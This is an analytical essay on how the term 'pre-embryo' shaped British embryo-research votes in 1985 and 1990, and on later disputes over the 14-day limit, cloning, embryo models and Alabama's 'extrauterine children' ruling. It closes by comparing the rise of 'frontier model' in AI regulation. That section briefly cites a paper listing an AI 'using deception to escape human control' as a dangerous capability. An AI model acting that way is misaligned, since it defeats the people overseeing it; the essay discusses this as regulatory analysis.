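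The comparison is a poor account of who was on which side. The Archbishop of York spoke for the research and the Bishop of London against it. Walton defended the research as a "committed Christian" and cited the Catholic philosopher Norman Ford's view that an individual begins at the primitive streak. Opponents quoted professors of genetics, and one opponent, the Catholic peer Lord Stallard, complained that the archbishop had offered a scientific argument when people needed a moral one.

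Stallard also had the best answer to Hailsham. He compared the advice to take no part to telling opponents of slavery that they need not own slaves. His comparison assumes that the embryo is a human being with rights, but Hailsham's tolerance assumes that it isn't, because nobody thinks that harming a person is a matter of private conscience. The case also differs from Galileo's in an important way. The Church condemned Galileo for what he taught, whereas Norfolk's amendment would have let scientists publish anything they liked about embryos but forbidden them to experiment on embryos. Anyone who already thinks of the embryo as a pre-embryo may miss this difference, because a ban on the experiments will look to them like a ban on knowledge.

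### A boundary to stop the slide

Opponents often feared a slippery slope, a phrase Mulkay (1997) used in the title of his book's last chapter, *Embryo research and the slippery slope*. Skeet asked why the limit should stay at fourteen days when it could become twenty, thirty or forty. In 1984 Lord Lauderdale wondered where the government would find enough qualified inspectors to tell a fourteen-day embryo from a fifteen-day one.

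The usual reply was that the limit would prevent the slide. Hansard records that in February 1990 the judge Lord Bridge called the limit "biologically sensible and defensible", and said he could not understand why it would be hard to maintain once Parliament had made it law. The Bishop of London had heard similar promises about the laws on divorce and abortion, and thought it "cloud cuckoo land" to believe them. When Stallard took up the bishop's point, Lord Diamond interrupted to say that Parliament would have to pass a new law before the limit could move. Stallard answered that he expected Parliament to do that.

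Diamond was right that scientists could not extend the limit by themselves. But a later Parliament could change it, and the bishop had predicted what later politicians would want.

The idea of the pre-embryo gave supporters a stronger reply. Lord Ennals, a former Health Secretary, said nobody was suggesting that scientists should destroy an embryo after fourteen days, "when an individual or the beginnings of an individual has been created". People who defended research for this reason were committed to opposing it at three weeks. Their argument turned the fourteen-day limit, which the committee had chosen partly because it was easy to count, into a boundary between two kinds of thing.

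The reply is only as reliable as the speaker's belief in it, though. Lord Jenkin, another former Health Secretary, supported the same limit but told peers that there were "no principles and no precedents" to derive it from and that the decision had to be a practical one. Someone who thinks this way might change the limit if the practical reasons changed. Jenkin and Ennals voted for the same clause, and an opponent could not tell how many of their colleagues agreed with each of them.

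### What reviewers made of the book

Mulkay's book combines these studies with work on party tactics, lobbying, the press and the role of women. It recounts the debate first, then examines the arguments. It contains little explicit theory, and most of its references to other research in the sociology of science are in the endnotes. As a result, the book is easy for a newcomer to follow, but Mulkay relies on his examples and says little in general terms about how a word changes what people think.

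In *Disrupted Boundaries*, a comment on the article about hope and fear, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (1995) argued that such rhetorics depend on talk of boundaries and on a related vocabulary of purity and pollution. In his 1984 speech, for example, Lauderdale feared that research would lead to a "mixed breed" and to the "debasement" of human reproduction, which are complaints about contamination more than about harm to any particular embryo. Their view would help explain why the two sides fought so hard over "pre-embryo", a name that moved a boundary.

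Jon Turney, a lecturer in science communication, called the book excellent in his Times Higher Education review, *Fertile ground for debate* (1997). He listed the new term first among the rhetorical advantages the book describes, because scientists "had the authority to define" what was in their dishes. Grobstein had published the word in 1979, so Turney was wrong to add that nobody had heard it before. But his point about authority is a good one, because a new biological term needed support from biologists, which members of the public didn't need in order to call a cell an unborn child.

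Turney's one serious criticism was that Mulkay relied entirely on documents and sometimes went beyond interpretation into speculation. He thought a few interviews would have been worthwhile. They might have helped settle the question that "and/or" leaves open, whether the word changed people's views or helped them express views they already held. But Bigg's later interviews with McLaren's collaborators suggest that Mulkay would mostly have learned how the scientists saw their own role in the debate, which is not always a good guide to what they did.

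## Did the word change the outcome?

Mulkay thought that "pre-embryo" had helped supporters of research, and the timing fits. In February 1985, when few people outside embryology had heard the word, the Commons backed Powell's bill for a ban by a majority of 172. By April 1990, when the Commons voted against a ban by a majority of 171, the body that supervised embryo research had been using the word for almost five years, McLaren had defended it in *Nature*, and peers had used it in debate.

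Unlike the medical arguments, the word also gave hesitant MPs who had backed Powell's bill on principle a way to change their votes without giving up that principle.

But many other things changed in those five years, so the timing can't show that the word made the difference. The votes are a better test, because Hansard lists every member who took part. If the word persuaded many opponents of research, many of Powell's supporters should have voted the other way in 1990.

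### How many members changed sides?

A name-by-name comparison of the Hansard list for 1985 with the one for 1990 gives these figures. Tellers count as not voting.

| In February 1985 | For the ban in April 1990 | Against the ban in April 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Powell's bill | 110 | 56 |
| Voted against Powell's bill | 0 | 44 |
| Did not vote, or was not yet an MP | 83 | 264 |
| Total | 193 | 364 |

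About seventy more of Powell's supporters took no part in 1990, many because they had left the Commons, as Powell himself had.

A third of Powell's supporters who voted again changed sides. In the last chapter of his book, Mulkay writes that the campaign for research won over "a substantial number" of people who had at first firmly opposed it. He is right about the number, although a single vote in 1985 doesn't show how firm anyone's opposition was. No one switched the other way, which would be a strange coincidence if members had changed their votes for unrelated personal reasons.

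But the ban would have failed by 308 to 249 even if all fifty-six had voted for it. The 210 members who voted on both occasions favoured the ban in 1990, by 110 to 100. Supporters of research won because the members who had not voted in February 1985 backed them by more than three to one.

Some of these members, such as Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock, were in the Commons in 1985 but did not vote. Others, such as Diane Abbott and David Blunkett, first entered it in 1987. The lists don't show what the absentees thought in 1985, and some may have favoured a ban and later changed their minds.

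The word "pre-embryo" changed the outcome only if at least 86 of the 364 members who voted against the ban, nearly a quarter, would have voted for it otherwise. That could have happened, but the lists alone give no reason to think it did.

The change in party balance at the 1987 election probably made little difference to the outcome. First Things reports that 51 per cent of Labour MPs and 88 per cent of Conservatives voted for a ban in 1985. These must be shares of those who voted, since 88 per cent of all Conservative MPs would be far more than the 238 MPs who supported the ban. About twenty seats moved from the Conservatives to Labour in 1987. If the new members had voted as their parties did in 1985, the ban would have lost about seven votes. The new members may also have differed from their predecessors in ways other than party, such as age.

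### The two votes offered different choices

An MP who disliked Powell's bill could stay in his constituency that Friday and reasonably expect it to run out of time. In 1990 MPs voted on a government bill, late on a Monday evening, knowing that the result would probably become law. This difference may explain much of the rise in turnout, even if no MP had changed his or her opinion.

The two votes also offered different alternatives. In 1985 members could vote to ban the research or to leave it without any law. According to Hansard, one supporter of Powell's bill told the House that a minister had given no firm prospect of government legislation, and that failing to act would create a presumption in favour of wider research. A member who wanted strict control, but not necessarily a ban, might have found this convincing. In 1990 the same member could vote to allow research under a licensing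 authority backed by criminal penalties. Some of the fifty-six may therefore have wanted strict control both times.

Opponents of Powell's bill already favoured licensing in 1985. The last of them to speak said that "we do not want unlicensed or unsupervised experimentation". He also thought that MPs had to consider the nature of the being in question. He was calling the title "Unborn Children (Protection) Bill" misleading when another member interrupted him to force the vote. So supporters of research could already argue, without the word "pre-embryo", that an early embryo was not a child. This argument lost in 1985 and won in 1990. Someone could credit the word for the change, but by then the argument also had a government bill behind it.

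### What else could have moved votes?

Organised lobbying is one possible explanation for the outcome. Turney, in his Times Higher Education review of Mulkay's book, calls the scientists' campaign extremely effective and notes that they were united while religious opinion was divided. But opponents of research were also well organised, as their petition and the plastic foetuses showed. If lobbying made the difference, it was probably because supporters brought patients and families to meet members, not because they lobbied more.

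Delay gave the campaign time to work. In *Political parties and ministerial tactics* (Mulkay 1997), critics accuse the government of "making consultation a substitute for action" in order to frustrate the parliamentary majority. Ministers replied that they were divided and had to remain neutral until members reached more agreement. Turney suspects that they quietly favoured the scientists. The division lists support at least the ministers' claim that they were divided, because four members of the Cabinet, David Waddington, Chris Patten, John Gummer and Peter Walker, voted for the ban in 1990. Whatever the motive, delay alone would have persuaded nobody. It mattered because opinion could change while the research continued, and opponents had reason to fear this. Hansard records Ken Hargreaves telling the Commons in 1986 that there was "still a huge majority" for protecting the embryo. He was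 not neutral, but if he was right, that majority had survived more than a year of public use of "pre-embryo".

The medical case also became stronger. Dafydd Wigley told the House in 1985 that research on genetic disorders could succeed within a few years, and by April 1990 Handyside's team had two patients pregnant after embryo testing. Even the supporter of Powell's bill who warned against waiting for the government admitted that the case for research into congenital handicaps, viewed in isolation, "sweeps away almost any barrier", but he resisted it because he thought it would justify almost any procedure. A member with the same doubts might have accepted the research once the benefit was visible and the law set a firm limit.

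The pregnancies can't explain everything, though, because the Lords rejected a ban by almost three to one ten weeks before *Nature* published the paper. By then peers had heard from families who hoped for such tests, and that may have been enough to persuade them. The paper may then have strengthened support in the Commons.

Finally, members had come to trust the people doing the research. On the day of the Commons vote, Kenneth Clarke pointed out that scientists could legally try to clone people or create human-animal hybrids. According to Hansard, he said that their own sense of responsibility and their "voluntary adherence" to the licensing authority's guidelines kept them from doing so. Nobody could have offered this reassurance from experience in 1985, because the authority did not yet exist.

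Trust in the authority is also hard to separate from the influence of the word, because the authority itself put "pre-embryo" into its guidelines. Members who respected its work could have accepted its vocabulary for that reason, or the vocabulary could have made its work look less troubling. Bigg describes a similar overlap between the word and embryo testing. The word, trust in the authority and embryo testing all appeared between 1985 and 1990, so comparing those two years cannot show how much each contributed.

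Some evidence suggests that the word was not essential. In February 1990 the Labour MP Alice Mahon proposed a motion to keep abortion out of the bill, which attracted 41 signatures, one of them later withdrawn. The motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology* (Mahon, 1990), refers to "embryos in the 14 days after fertilisation". That is close to the plain description one would substitute for "pre-embryo" to test whether an argument depends on the term. The motion was about procedure and did not defend the research, so it is only weak evidence. But Mahon, who voted against the ban in April, evidently saw no need to avoid the word "embryo" when she appealed to other MPs.

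Virginia Bottomley, who closed the debate for the government on 23 April, did not rely on a definition either. According to Hansard, she quoted the Lord Chancellor's view that members should first understand the facts, after which the matter was "entirely for moral judgment". This left members to decide the embryo's status themselves, whereas "pre-embryo" could suggest that biologists had already settled it.

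The word probably helped some members explain, and perhaps accept, a vote for which they also had other reasons. It seems much less likely that 86 members would have voted for a ban if scientists had kept saying "early embryo". Better evidence would come from letters, diaries or interviews in which the 56 explained why they had changed. Even those would need to be read with care, since few politicians would admit that a word had swayed them.

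### The Netherlands

Kirejczyk (1999), in *Parliamentary cultures and human embryos*, found that the British and Dutch debates shared some arguments but ended very differently. Dutch politicians drafted several bills on embryos but withdrew each one before it reached Parliament. This suggests that the arguments used in Britain were not enough on their own to produce a permissive law. Kirejczyk looked for the explanation in the political parties, the scientists' lobby and the part women played as speakers.

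Her comparison counts against the idea that good arguments win wherever people make them. It is less informative about "pre-embryo", because two debates can use the same arguments without both using the term. The countries also differed in other ways. Dutch governments are coalitions that often include Christian parties, so a dispute over embryo research can threaten the government. Even in December 2025, when Dutch MPs approved a bill to let scientists create embryos for research, two small Christian parties had signalled that the vote would affect their willingness to join a future coalition (NL Times, 2025). British MPs had a free vote, and the government had a large majority of its own, so neither result would have brought it down.

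The Dutch failure to legislate was also temporary. A fourteen-day limit has applied in the Netherlands since 2002, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Fate of 28-day embryo research proposal remains unclear following Dutch election*. The comparison is therefore better evidence of why Britain acted early than of why it chose to permit research at all.

### The United States and Germany

In the United States, the Tennessee Supreme Court accepted the term "preembryo" in *Davis v. Davis* but did not adopt Grobstein's original view of the embryo's moral status. It held that the couple's frozen embryos were neither persons nor property and deserved special respect because of their potential. The former wife wanted to donate the embryos to another couple, and the former husband did not want to become a father. The court decided for him because it thought his interest in avoiding parenthood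 outweighed her interest in donating the embryos. Replacing "preembryo" with "frozen embryo" throughout this reasoning would not change the result.

The word had still less effect on federal policy. Since 1996, Congress's annual spending laws have barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Their definition of an embryo covers any organism derived from human eggs or sperm by fertilisation, so no earlier stage is exempt. A term can therefore be common among doctors, and even appear in a court's judgment, without persuading a legislature.

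The American outcome was a partial defeat for supporters of research, because the condition restricts only federal money. Scientists with private funds could continue their work in states that allowed it, with no national fourteen-day limit. American policy was stricter than British policy on public money and looser on private research, so a comparison of the two countries can't rank them on a single scale and treat the difference as the effect of a word.

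In the same year that Britain passed its Act, the German parliament made it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose that does not serve its preservation. In *Borderlands of Life*, Jasanoff and Metzler compare Britain, Germany and the United States over twenty-five years. They trace the differences to each state's basic understanding of its responsibilities towards human life, which they call its bioconstitutional foundations. On this account, a country's institutions and legal traditions strongly influence how its politicians receive a claim about embryos, whatever the embryos are called.

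Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, gives a good reason to take this seriously. She finds systematic differences between the same three countries on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetic modification. A name for the first fourteen days of an embryo's life could hardly explain a pattern that extends to abortion and genetically modified organisms. Still, Robertson (2004), the law professor who testified in *Davis*, notes important differences among countries grouped as permissive or restrictive, and points out that positions shift as new techniques appear.

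National traditions are also a poor explanation for a rapid change within one country. Britain had the same constitution in 1985 and 1990, yet fifty-six of its MPs changed sides. Traditions can help explain why many of them saw a licensing authority as a natural solution, but not why they accepted it in 1990 after voting for a ban five years earlier. The new bill, the campaign, the medical results and the word itself are all more plausible explanations for that change.

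## What became of the word and the limit after 1990?

The word "pre-embryo" did not last long after the campaign that had made it famous. Its use in biomedical papers grew through the 1990s and then declined, while other names for the embryo before implantation continued to become more common. By 2012, according to Ferrer Colomer and Pastor, "pre-embryo" hardly appeared in new reports on reproductive technology. The fourteen-day limit is still the law in Britain.

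### Why the word faded

The American neurobiologist Maureen Condic searched PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature, on 17 March 2006 and found 309 publications that used "preembryo" or "pre-embryo", according to a National Review opinion piece by Thomas Berg, a Catholic priest who opposed embryo research. Of the 282 in English, 96 were law reviews, ethics papers or commentary, and 186 were scientific papers. "Embryo" appeared without the newer word in 345,344 publications, and Berg concluded that "embryo" was about a thousand times more common.

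That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because "embryo" covers mice, chickens and frogs at every stage, whereas "pre-embryo" was mainly a word for human beings in their first fortnight. A fairer comparison would have been with "preimplantation embryo". Still, 186 papers in twenty-seven years is few for a word that its supporters had recommended as the clearer scientific term. The database's indexers use "embryo" in the broad sense. *Embryo Research* (2003), an entry in MeSH, their list of subject headings, defines the human period as running from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week.

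Ferrer Colomer and Pastor think that supporters of research gradually abandoned the word once it had served what they see as its purpose, avoiding the ethics of destroying embryos. The dates do not fit this very well. In Britain supporters reached their goal in 1990, and the word kept becoming more common for years afterwards. Its use then declined during a new dispute over embryonic stem cells, when a reassuring name would have been just as useful to them.

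A simpler explanation for the decline of "pre-embryo" is that embryologists already had "preimplantation embryo", which applies to mouse embryos as well as human ones. That phrase had been available all along, so its availability does not explain the rise of "pre-embryo". Politics probably drew attention to the term, and few laboratories had a use for it afterwards.

The word "pre-embryo" had also become an embarrassment, and by 2005 it was a well-known example of how a change of terms could be used against scientists. That year, members of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, discussed whether to stop calling the product of cloning an embryo. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in National Review, called this a "bizarre semantic debate" and warned that people would accuse scientists of dodging moral issues by changing the terms. *Nature* had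 made much the same complaint about "pre-embryo" in 1987.

"Pre-embryo" lasted longer in American courts. The Colorado Supreme Court still used it in 2018, in *In re Marriage of Rooks*, for a divorcing couple's frozen embryos. The term has not made such cases easier to decide. Leslie Meltzer Henry, a law professor quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026), counts more than 500 American cases about frozen embryos since 1980. The highest courts of nine states have ruled on disputes between the intended parents but have not arrived at a consistent standard.

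### Was a cloned embryo an embryo?

In 1998 the American biologist James Thomson derived the first line of human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. Scientists hoped to use these cells to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but obtaining them meant destroying a blastocyst. The 1990 Act did not permit embryo research into diseases of this kind. In December 2000 the Commons voted by 366 to 174 for regulations that added three permitted purposes: learning more about embryonic development, learning more about serious disease, and applying that knowledge to treatments. The Lords approved the regulations in January 2001.

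Opponents predicted in 1990 that Parliament would loosen the law. Parliament expanded the list of permitted purposes within eleven years but left the fourteen-day limit unchanged.

Some of the new research would involve cloning. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, and stimulates the egg to divide. Supporters called this "therapeutic cloning", to distinguish it from cloning a baby, or "cell nuclear replacement", which leaves out both "cloning" and "embryo". The technique also exposed a problem with the Act, because the Act's definition of an embryo depended on fertilisation and cloned embryos are made without it.

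Bruno Quintavalle, who campaigned against embryo research for the ProLife Alliance, asked the courts to rule that a cloned embryo was therefore not an embryo under the Act. The High Court agreed with him in November 2001. His victory meant that nobody needed a licence to clone human embryos and no statute clearly prevented a doctor from placing a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing one there a crime. The Court of Appeal then reversed the High Court's decision, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed Quintavalle's appeal.

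Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation because in 1990 nobody knew another way to make one. He read the phrase about fertilisation as fixing the time from which the law applied, and thought Parliament would have had no reason to leave cloned embryos unregulated. He said that an Act about dogs could not apply to cats, but could apply to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after it was passed.

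The two sides had swapped their usual positions. An opponent of research was arguing for a narrow definition of "embryo" to expose a gap that Parliament would have to debate again. The government, which supported the research, defended a broad definition because it brought cloned embryos under the licensing system. Supporters had wanted a narrower word in the 1980s to reassure the public, but after 1990 a broad word reassured people better because it meant a regulator was in charge.

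### "Human admixed embryos"

Women's eggs were scarce, so some scientists proposed putting human nuclei into eggs from cows or rabbits. The resulting embryos' DNA would be almost entirely human. Newspapers wrote of "hybrids" and "chimeras", and the government's 2007 draft bill called them "inter-species embryos". Parliament settled on "human admixed embryo" in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008.

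"Admixed" suggests a human embryo with a little of something else in it. The word describes a cow's egg with a human nucleus fairly well, but it is a poor description of an embryo made from a human egg and an animal's sperm, which the term also covers. Opponents preferred stronger language. At Easter 2008 Cardinal Keith O'Brien, the leader of the Catholic Church in Scotland, spoke of experiments "of Frankenstein proportion". Mulkay had rarely found such explicit references among opponents in the 1980s. In May the Commons rejected a ban on admixed embryos by 336 to 176.

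The new category, the admixed embryo, did not suggest that the embryo mattered less, as "pre-embryo" had. Researchers needed a licence to make an admixed embryo and were not allowed to place it in a woman. The fourteen-day limit also applied, according to the statement on the time limit by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Scientists made little use of the permission because by then they had learned to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells without making an embryo.

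The 2008 Act also removed the words about completed fertilisation. British law now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which barely specifies what counts as one. The Act lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, extend the term to new kinds of entity by regulation.

### When scientists reached the limit

For its first twenty-five years the fourteen-day limit did not restrict researchers in practice, because they could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. In May 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported, in *Nature Cell Biology* and *Nature* respectively, that they had grown embryos for twelve or thirteen days. They had found conditions in which an embryo attached to the bottom of a dish roughly as it attaches to the uterus, then kept organising itself, forming new cavities and cell types without contact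 with a mother's tissue. Both teams ended their experiments because of the fourteen-day rule, which scientists in New York followed as a professional guideline although no federal law required it.

These embryos were past the stage of implantation, so "preimplantation embryo" was the wrong name for them. They would have counted as pre-embryos under the Voluntary Licensing Authority's definition, but both teams called them human embryos.

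Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge team, thought a longer limit would help scientists explain why development goes wrong. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, she did not want the limit extended without a consensus among the public, ethicists and scientists. The IVF specialist Simon Fishel was keener and told reporters that the benefits of extending it to about twenty-eight days would be "enormous".

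### Fourteen days or twenty-eight?

The figure of twenty-eight days comes from a gap in the evidence. Researchers can study embryos in the dish up to day fourteen, and from about day twenty-eight they can examine tissue from miscarried pregnancies. They know what happens in between mainly from old collections of specimens. In those two weeks the layers of the body form, the heart starts to beat and the neural tube closes. Conditions such as spina bifida begin when the tube fails to close. An ethicist writing for the Progress Educational Trust (now known as PET) argued that it made "ethical and scientific sense" to open this period to research.

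In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law, set out several arguments for keeping the present limit. Supporters of extension had not said clearly what benefits they expected. Scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development, so it might be premature to ask for the third and fourth. To critics, relaxing a limit as soon as it began to restrict anyone looked like a classic slippery slope. Montgomery added that even people who do not oppose embryo research could think public confidence depends on the rule being a real constraint.

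The objection about confidence is the most serious of these. In 1990 the strict limit allowed ministers to tell worried members that research on older embryos was not under discussion. If Parliament moves the limit when scientists ask, members will have less reason to believe the same assurance next time.

Extending the limit to twenty-eight days would also mean giving up the argument that no individual exists yet, which the term "pre-embryo" had expressed. At twenty-eight days the embryo is a single individual with a head, a tail and a beating heart, so supporters have to argue instead that it cannot yet feel anything, or that the benefits are great enough.

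In November 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend letting researchers apply case by case to keep embryos for up to twenty-eight days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak.

Both sides claim public support. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, complained that the HFEA had ignored "overwhelming opposition" in its own consultation. But a consultation, like the letters of 1983, is a poor guide to national opinion. PET's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* reports that many participants in a public dialogue favoured some extension. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme with an interest in the answer, helped to fund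 the dialogue. Participants in such exercises have time to learn about the subject, but there are too few of them to represent the country.

Ministers have not extended the limit. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron said in a written answer that her department had "no current plans" to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the regulator, the HFEA, asked the Lords to consider a power to extend the limit by regulation. The government replied that it could not reform the Act in the current session but was considering options (Hansard, 2026). In its briefing for that debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA concentrated on patients and clinics and did not mention a longer limit. It also defended the embryo's special status, arguing that the embryo's potential makes it "different from all other human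 tissue". The HFEA's voluntary predecessor had preferred the term "pre-embryo", which played down this potential.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the 14-day limit and planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026, together with the results of another public dialogue. Advisers to the dialogue asked that its report include people who wanted a lower limit or none at all, according to the minutes in *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026).

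Other countries have kept the fourteen-day limit while relaxing other rules. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, a practice four of the Warnock dissenters had opposed. Scientists may keep these embryos for no more than fourteen days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

### Is an embryo model an embryo?

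Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a model that looked much like a fourteen-day embryo after about eight days of growth. Counting days is therefore of little use for regulating these models. A scientist can start from cells that are already partway through development, and the model might even reach a later stage without forming a primitive streak.

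Journalists called embryo-like structures grown from stem cells "synthetic embryos". The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that they were not synthetic, since they consist of living human cells, and were not embryos either. Most researchers now say "stem cell-based embryo model". "Synthetic embryo" suits journalists because it makes a better and more alarming headline, while "model" suits researchers because it suggests a replica that nobody need worry about.

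At present "model" is the more accurate word. When Chinese researchers transferred similar structures made from monkey cells into female monkeys, a few showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, says that no laboratory model can yet develop into a human being. People applied "pre-embryo", by contrast, to embryos that doctors were routinely using to produce babies.

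The society's 2021 guidelines had divided the models into "integrated" ones, which include the tissues that support a fetus, and "non-integrated" ones, which lack some of them. McLaren had used those supporting tissues to argue that most of an early embryo was not really embryo. The guidelines set stricter review for models with these tissues, because a model without them could not develop far. In 2025 the society dropped the division and recommended suitable oversight for every three-dimensional model. It also ruled out placing any model in a uterus, or growing one in the laboratory long enough that it might survive as a baby.

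British law has no specific rule for embryo models. Scientists follow a voluntary code, and the Nuffield Council wants Parliament to distinguish the models from embryos in law. The Council would also ban transferring them into a person or an animal and prevent the development of any that could feel pain, according to PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*. This would give researchers certainty, but it relies on the models remaining unable to develop into a baby. If one could, only its origin would distinguish it from an embryo, and the judges in Quintavalle's case refused to let origin decide what counts as an embryo.

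Another proposal defines the embryo by what it can become. In the journal *Cell* in 2023, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues suggested that an embryo is a group of human cells that has the potential to form a fetus, given the right supporting tissues and a uterus or its equivalent. A sufficiently complete model would then count as an embryo, and a fertilised egg that could never develop might not. The definition is based on a feature many people care about, but it is hard to apply because the direct test would be to place the model in a woman's uterus. Rivron and his colleagues proposed indirect evidence, such as how closely a model matches an embryo and whether equivalent animal models produce live young.

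Such wording can have legal consequences, as it did in Australia. The law there already covers entities that could develop as far as the primitive streak, and in 2021 the regulator decided that models called iBlastoids were embryos, so researchers needed a licence to make them. In September 2026, Starr (2026) described a new ethical framework from Naomi Moris and colleagues in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* Asking which features are morally relevant is a better place to start than choosing a name.

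### "Extrauterine children" in Alabama

In December 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. Three couples sued under an 1872 law that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a child. In February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that the couples could sue because the law covered "extrauterine children", meaning unborn children outside the uterus.

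The Alabama court had already applied the statute to fetuses at every stage of pregnancy, and it found nothing in the text that excluded a child because of its location. A dissenting judge, Greg Cook, replied that nobody in 1872 could have understood the word "child" to include a frozen embryo. Like the House of Lords in 2003, the court was applying an old statute to something its drafters had never seen. Lord Bingham had asked what Parliament was trying to regulate, whereas the Alabama majority relied on the meaning of "child".

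The phrase does the opposite of "pre-embryo" by putting a cluster of cells in the same category as a schoolchild. The claim under the 1872 law depended on that. Describing the embryos as "frozen embryos a few days old" would have made clear how much the court needed to justify, without making the couples' loss any smaller.

Several clinics stopped IVF treatment within days, fearing what an accident might cost them. The lawyer Julia Hesse, who represents fertility clinics, points out in the Harvard Gazette that they charge perhaps $500 or $1,000 a year to store embryos while facing unlimited liability. In March 2024 Alabama's legislature protected IVF providers from lawsuits and prosecution over the death of embryos, but it did not decide whether an embryo is a child.

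## Does "frontier model" settle a value question by definition?

Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have been deciding which AI systems need special rules. Three American states apply such rules to "frontier models", a label about as new to the public as "pre-embryo" was in 1985. The European Union regulates many of the same systems under a different name. In each case, whether the rules cover a system depends largely on a number, much as the rules for embryos depend on a count of days.

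### How the label spread

The term "frontier model" builds on an earlier one, "foundation model". A large group of Stanford researchers introduced that term in August 2021 for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. The Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik objected to the name, calling such models "castles in the air" because they learned language without any experience of the world it describes.

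Two years later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed special rules for "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and using deception to escape human control. They wanted safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

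Eight of the twenty-four authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research laboratory. Most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. The authors noted that being listed did not mean that a person agreed with every claim or that their employer endorsed the paper.

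Later that July, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its members. They defined frontier models as large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where it used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It also used the label in the title of a guide, "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety". *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate these models, cites the guide.

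By the end of 2023, "frontier model" had two meanings. Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that might be dangerous, while the Forum and the British government used it for the most advanced models. Some of the paper's authors preferred a definition of the second kind, because the first requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. The two meanings probably covered much the same models at the time. But a speaker who switches from one to the other can make it seem obvious that the most advanced models are the ones to regulate, much as Annex A made it seem obvious that most of a blastocyst was not an embryo.

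The origin of "frontier model" gives some grounds for suspicion, though fewer than the origin of "pre-embryo". British embryologists promoted a word that helped to keep their own work legal, whereas the company employees who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) helped to name a category that would put their employers under new duties. Companies can still gain from such duties if smaller rivals cannot afford them. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that regulators who depend on industry's expertise may come to favour industry. "Frontier" is also a flattering word for a company to apply to its own products.

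### How a number got into the law

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. They thought a developer should be able to find out before building a model whether the rules would apply, so a legal definition could not depend on tests of the finished product. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and they gave 10^26 arithmetic operations as an example. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that models trained with more computation are more likely to be dangerous because they tend to be more capable.

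In October 2023 President Biden used the same figure in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on such models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law. The Illinois threshold matches the one in the order, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California as the first state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its source. The law covers models designed for general use and trained on broad data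 with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

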